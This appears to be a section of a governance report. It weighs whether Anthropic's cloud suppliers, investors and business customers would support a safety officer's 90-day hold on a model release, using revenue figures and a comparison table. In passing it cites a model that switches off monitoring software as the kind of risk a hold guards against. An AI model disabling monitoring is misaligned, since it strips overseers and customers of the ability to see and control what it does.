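| Company | Least that Anthropic must spend | Further funding on offer | Cap on its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion by 2033 | Up to $20 billion, partly tied to Anthropic's revenue | 14.99 percent |
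| Amazon | $110.0 billion by 2036 | Up to $15 billion, tied to computing capacity | 12 percent |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion by 2033 | None known | None known |

In theory, cloud companies could enforce an officer's hold better than almost anyone. A model cannot run without computing power, and 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). But a cloud company earns money each time a customer uses Claude, and it needs Anthropic to prosper for years to collect what Anthropic has promised to pay.

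A cloud company that supported the officer would have to explain its motives. Google owned roughly 14 percent of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026). If lost sales are treated as lost profit, an investor with a similar stake in the company in the 90-day example would lose about $530 million from the hold. Google would gain overall if customers moved more than that amount of spending to its own model, Gemini. Management could therefore dismiss Google's support for the hold as a rival's attempt to slow the company down, and might be right. Competition authorities might also ask why a company with its own model had cut off another company's.

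SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, has the clearest way to end its deal. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's computing capacity, but Zinner reports that after initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI gave notice on the first day of a 90-day hold, Anthropic would lose the capacity on the day the hold ended. SpaceXAI is a direct competitor, so its power to cancel threatens the whole company, and a safety officer could hardly rely on it for support.

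Outsiders can't identify all of these relationships. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen ties, only four of which were named in both. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

### Does the money reward delay or speed?

Google's funding rewards speed most directly. Anthropic can draw the $20 billion until December 2030, but Google can postpone payments tied to targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. According to Rijo's summary of the filed exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to such targets. The targets are blacked out, but Anthropic says it has always exceeded them.

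A 90-day hold at Anthropic's scale would cost about $6.4 billion in sales, a little less than a tenth of a year's revenue. The hold could therefore make Anthropic miss a target only if the company would otherwise have beaten that target by less than a tenth. If Google then withheld the whole $20 billion for a year, and Anthropic borrowed that amount at 9 percent, the rate on the notes it uses to pay Broadcom for chips, it would pay $1.8 billion in interest. That would add more than a quarter to the cost of the hold.

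Anthropic could avoid the loan by using its own cash. It held $131 billion before its share offering, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The clause would be much more dangerous at a poorer company. Google and Anthropic could also remove the problem by agreeing to exclude from the revenue test any period when a model was under a documented safety hold.

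Amazon provides its $15 billion in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Holding back a finished model does not delay data center construction, so it does not affect these payments.

Minimum spending commitments add pressure to release models quickly. AdValorem puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days. Anthropic has to pay this largely from sales, and it owes most of the money whether or not it releases a model.

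*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an extra $5 billion of short-term computing power turned a quarterly operating profit of $974 million into a loss. A safety hold costing $6.4 billion would be just as visible to investors.

The companies that provide this money have almost no votes. They mostly hold Class N shares, which become voting shares only if the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon therefore could not vote against directors who had overruled a safety officer, or for directors who promised faster releases. Public shareholders do have votes, though fewer than the founders. Executives whose bonuses depend on a launch have a personal reason to resist the officer. Shareholders could therefore press directors on how a delay would affect pay, which is part of the 90-day stress test that Sharma recommends to boards.

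### Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI

OpenAI has depended more on Microsoft than Anthropic does on any single supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81 percent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products in 2025, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. After the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and had rights to use its models until 2032.

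OpenAI now spreads its purchases more widely. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in OpenAI contracts for computing power, including $250 billion with Microsoft and about $300 billion with Oracle. All of Oracle's total on that list comes from OpenAI, so Oracle has as much reason to fear a split as OpenAI does.

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major releases. This is the closest any supplier or investor has come to backing a safety officer. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

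A joint board can give an officer a hearing outside the company, and people at Microsoft could ask questions that OpenAI's own staff were reluctant to ask. But Microsoft was waiting to put the same model into its own products, and the review did not stop it when it was in a hurry. In November 2023 Microsoft also used its influence to help reinstate OpenAI's chief executive, which suggests that it valued continuity at OpenAI more than the board's authority.

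### Do large businesses pay for reliability?

Big customers might back the officer, mainly because they care a great deal about whether software behaves as promised. The investment site inter.capital argues that Anthropic's public-benefit status, its Trust and its published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defense and healthcare, where buyers check a supplier's governance before they sign. More than 1,000 businesses spend over $1 million a year on Claude.

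If that is right, a safety officer is a commercial asset. A bank has to show its regulator what its systems did and why, so a model that switches off monitoring software is a problem for the bank as well as the public. Management could present the hold to such customers as proof that the company tests its products properly, and might lose fewer of them than the 2 percent assumed in the example.

The evidence that governance itself wins sales is thin, and inter.capital writes for prospective investors. Customers do react to problems that affect them directly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's growth had slowed. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several models and to a data retention issue with Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Corporate lawyers read closely how long a supplier keeps a customer's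 data. They could also start checking who can dismiss the safety officer, if buyers came to see that as a warning about the product.

Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) describes customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company acknowledged that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

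### Customers, suppliers and investors on the six tests

| Test | Large customers | Cloud suppliers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weak: they could demand notice of a dismissal, but no known AI contract includes it | None: no known term protects the officer | Weak: strategic investors have no votes, and the founders can outvote the rest |
| Resources | None: they pay the company, and management sets the budget | Weak: they could reserve computing power for safety tests but are not known to do so | Weak: their money goes to management |
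| Information | Partial: they see how released models behave | Weak: they run the computers but have no known right to test results | Weak: financial reports rarely mention a hold |
| Enforcement | Weak alone, fairly strong if many refuse the new model | Strong in theory: they could stop selling the model | Weak: Google can defer money over missed revenue but not over safety |
| Durability | Weak: many can leave at any time, and contracts expire | Fairly strong: the main contracts last until 2033 or later | Moderate: owners can sell their shares |
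| Willingness | Mixed: banks want reliability, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits | Weak: they earn more when customers use the models, and they have rival products | Weak: a hold lowers the revenue behind their shares |

### The 90-day hold, with customers who can wait

Customers would have the most influence if they could refuse a new model without leaving the company. Suppose the company in the 90-day example has promised its business customers to tell them within a day if management overrules a safety hold, and to let them keep the old model at the same price until the officer lifts the hold. The chief executive releases the new model despite the hold, and the company notifies its customers.

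A cautious bank can now protect itself by doing nothing. Let *s* be the share of the new model's expected sales that would come from customers who decide to wait. Releasing the model early then brings in only (1 − *s*) × $3 billion over the 90 days. The company also expects to lose $1 billion from an accident that the hold would prevent. If no customers leave because of the delay, the hold is the cheaper choice when

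(1 − *s*) × $3 billion < $1 billion,

or when *s* is more than two-thirds. If the delay still drives away customers worth $0.8 billion, *s* has to be more than about 93 percent.

Two-thirds is conceivable at a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses. It is much less likely at a company that sells mainly to consumers, who have no negotiated contract and may never hear about the hold. The clause also doesn't reduce the danger from customers who adopt the model immediately, and one careless customer may be enough to cause the accident.

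The cloud companies could apply more pressure. If 48 percent of the new model's sales normally went through their marketplaces, refusing to carry that model alone would cost the company up to $1.4 billion over 90 days, less than half the cost of the hold. Some customers would buy directly instead. If the cloud companies stopped selling all of the company's models, up to $6.2 billion of revenue would be at risk, and management would probably accept the hold. But the cloud companies would lose their fees, anger customers who depended on the older models and invite questions about their rival products. They would be more likely to wait and see whether anything went wrong.

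The officer can expect even less support from investors. Delaying the model costs shareholders about $2.8 billion, and a funder with a revenue target could postpone its next payment. The officer would do better to approach investors before there is a model in dispute, when they would give up little by accepting a clause that pauses revenue targets and executives' bonus deadlines during a hold.
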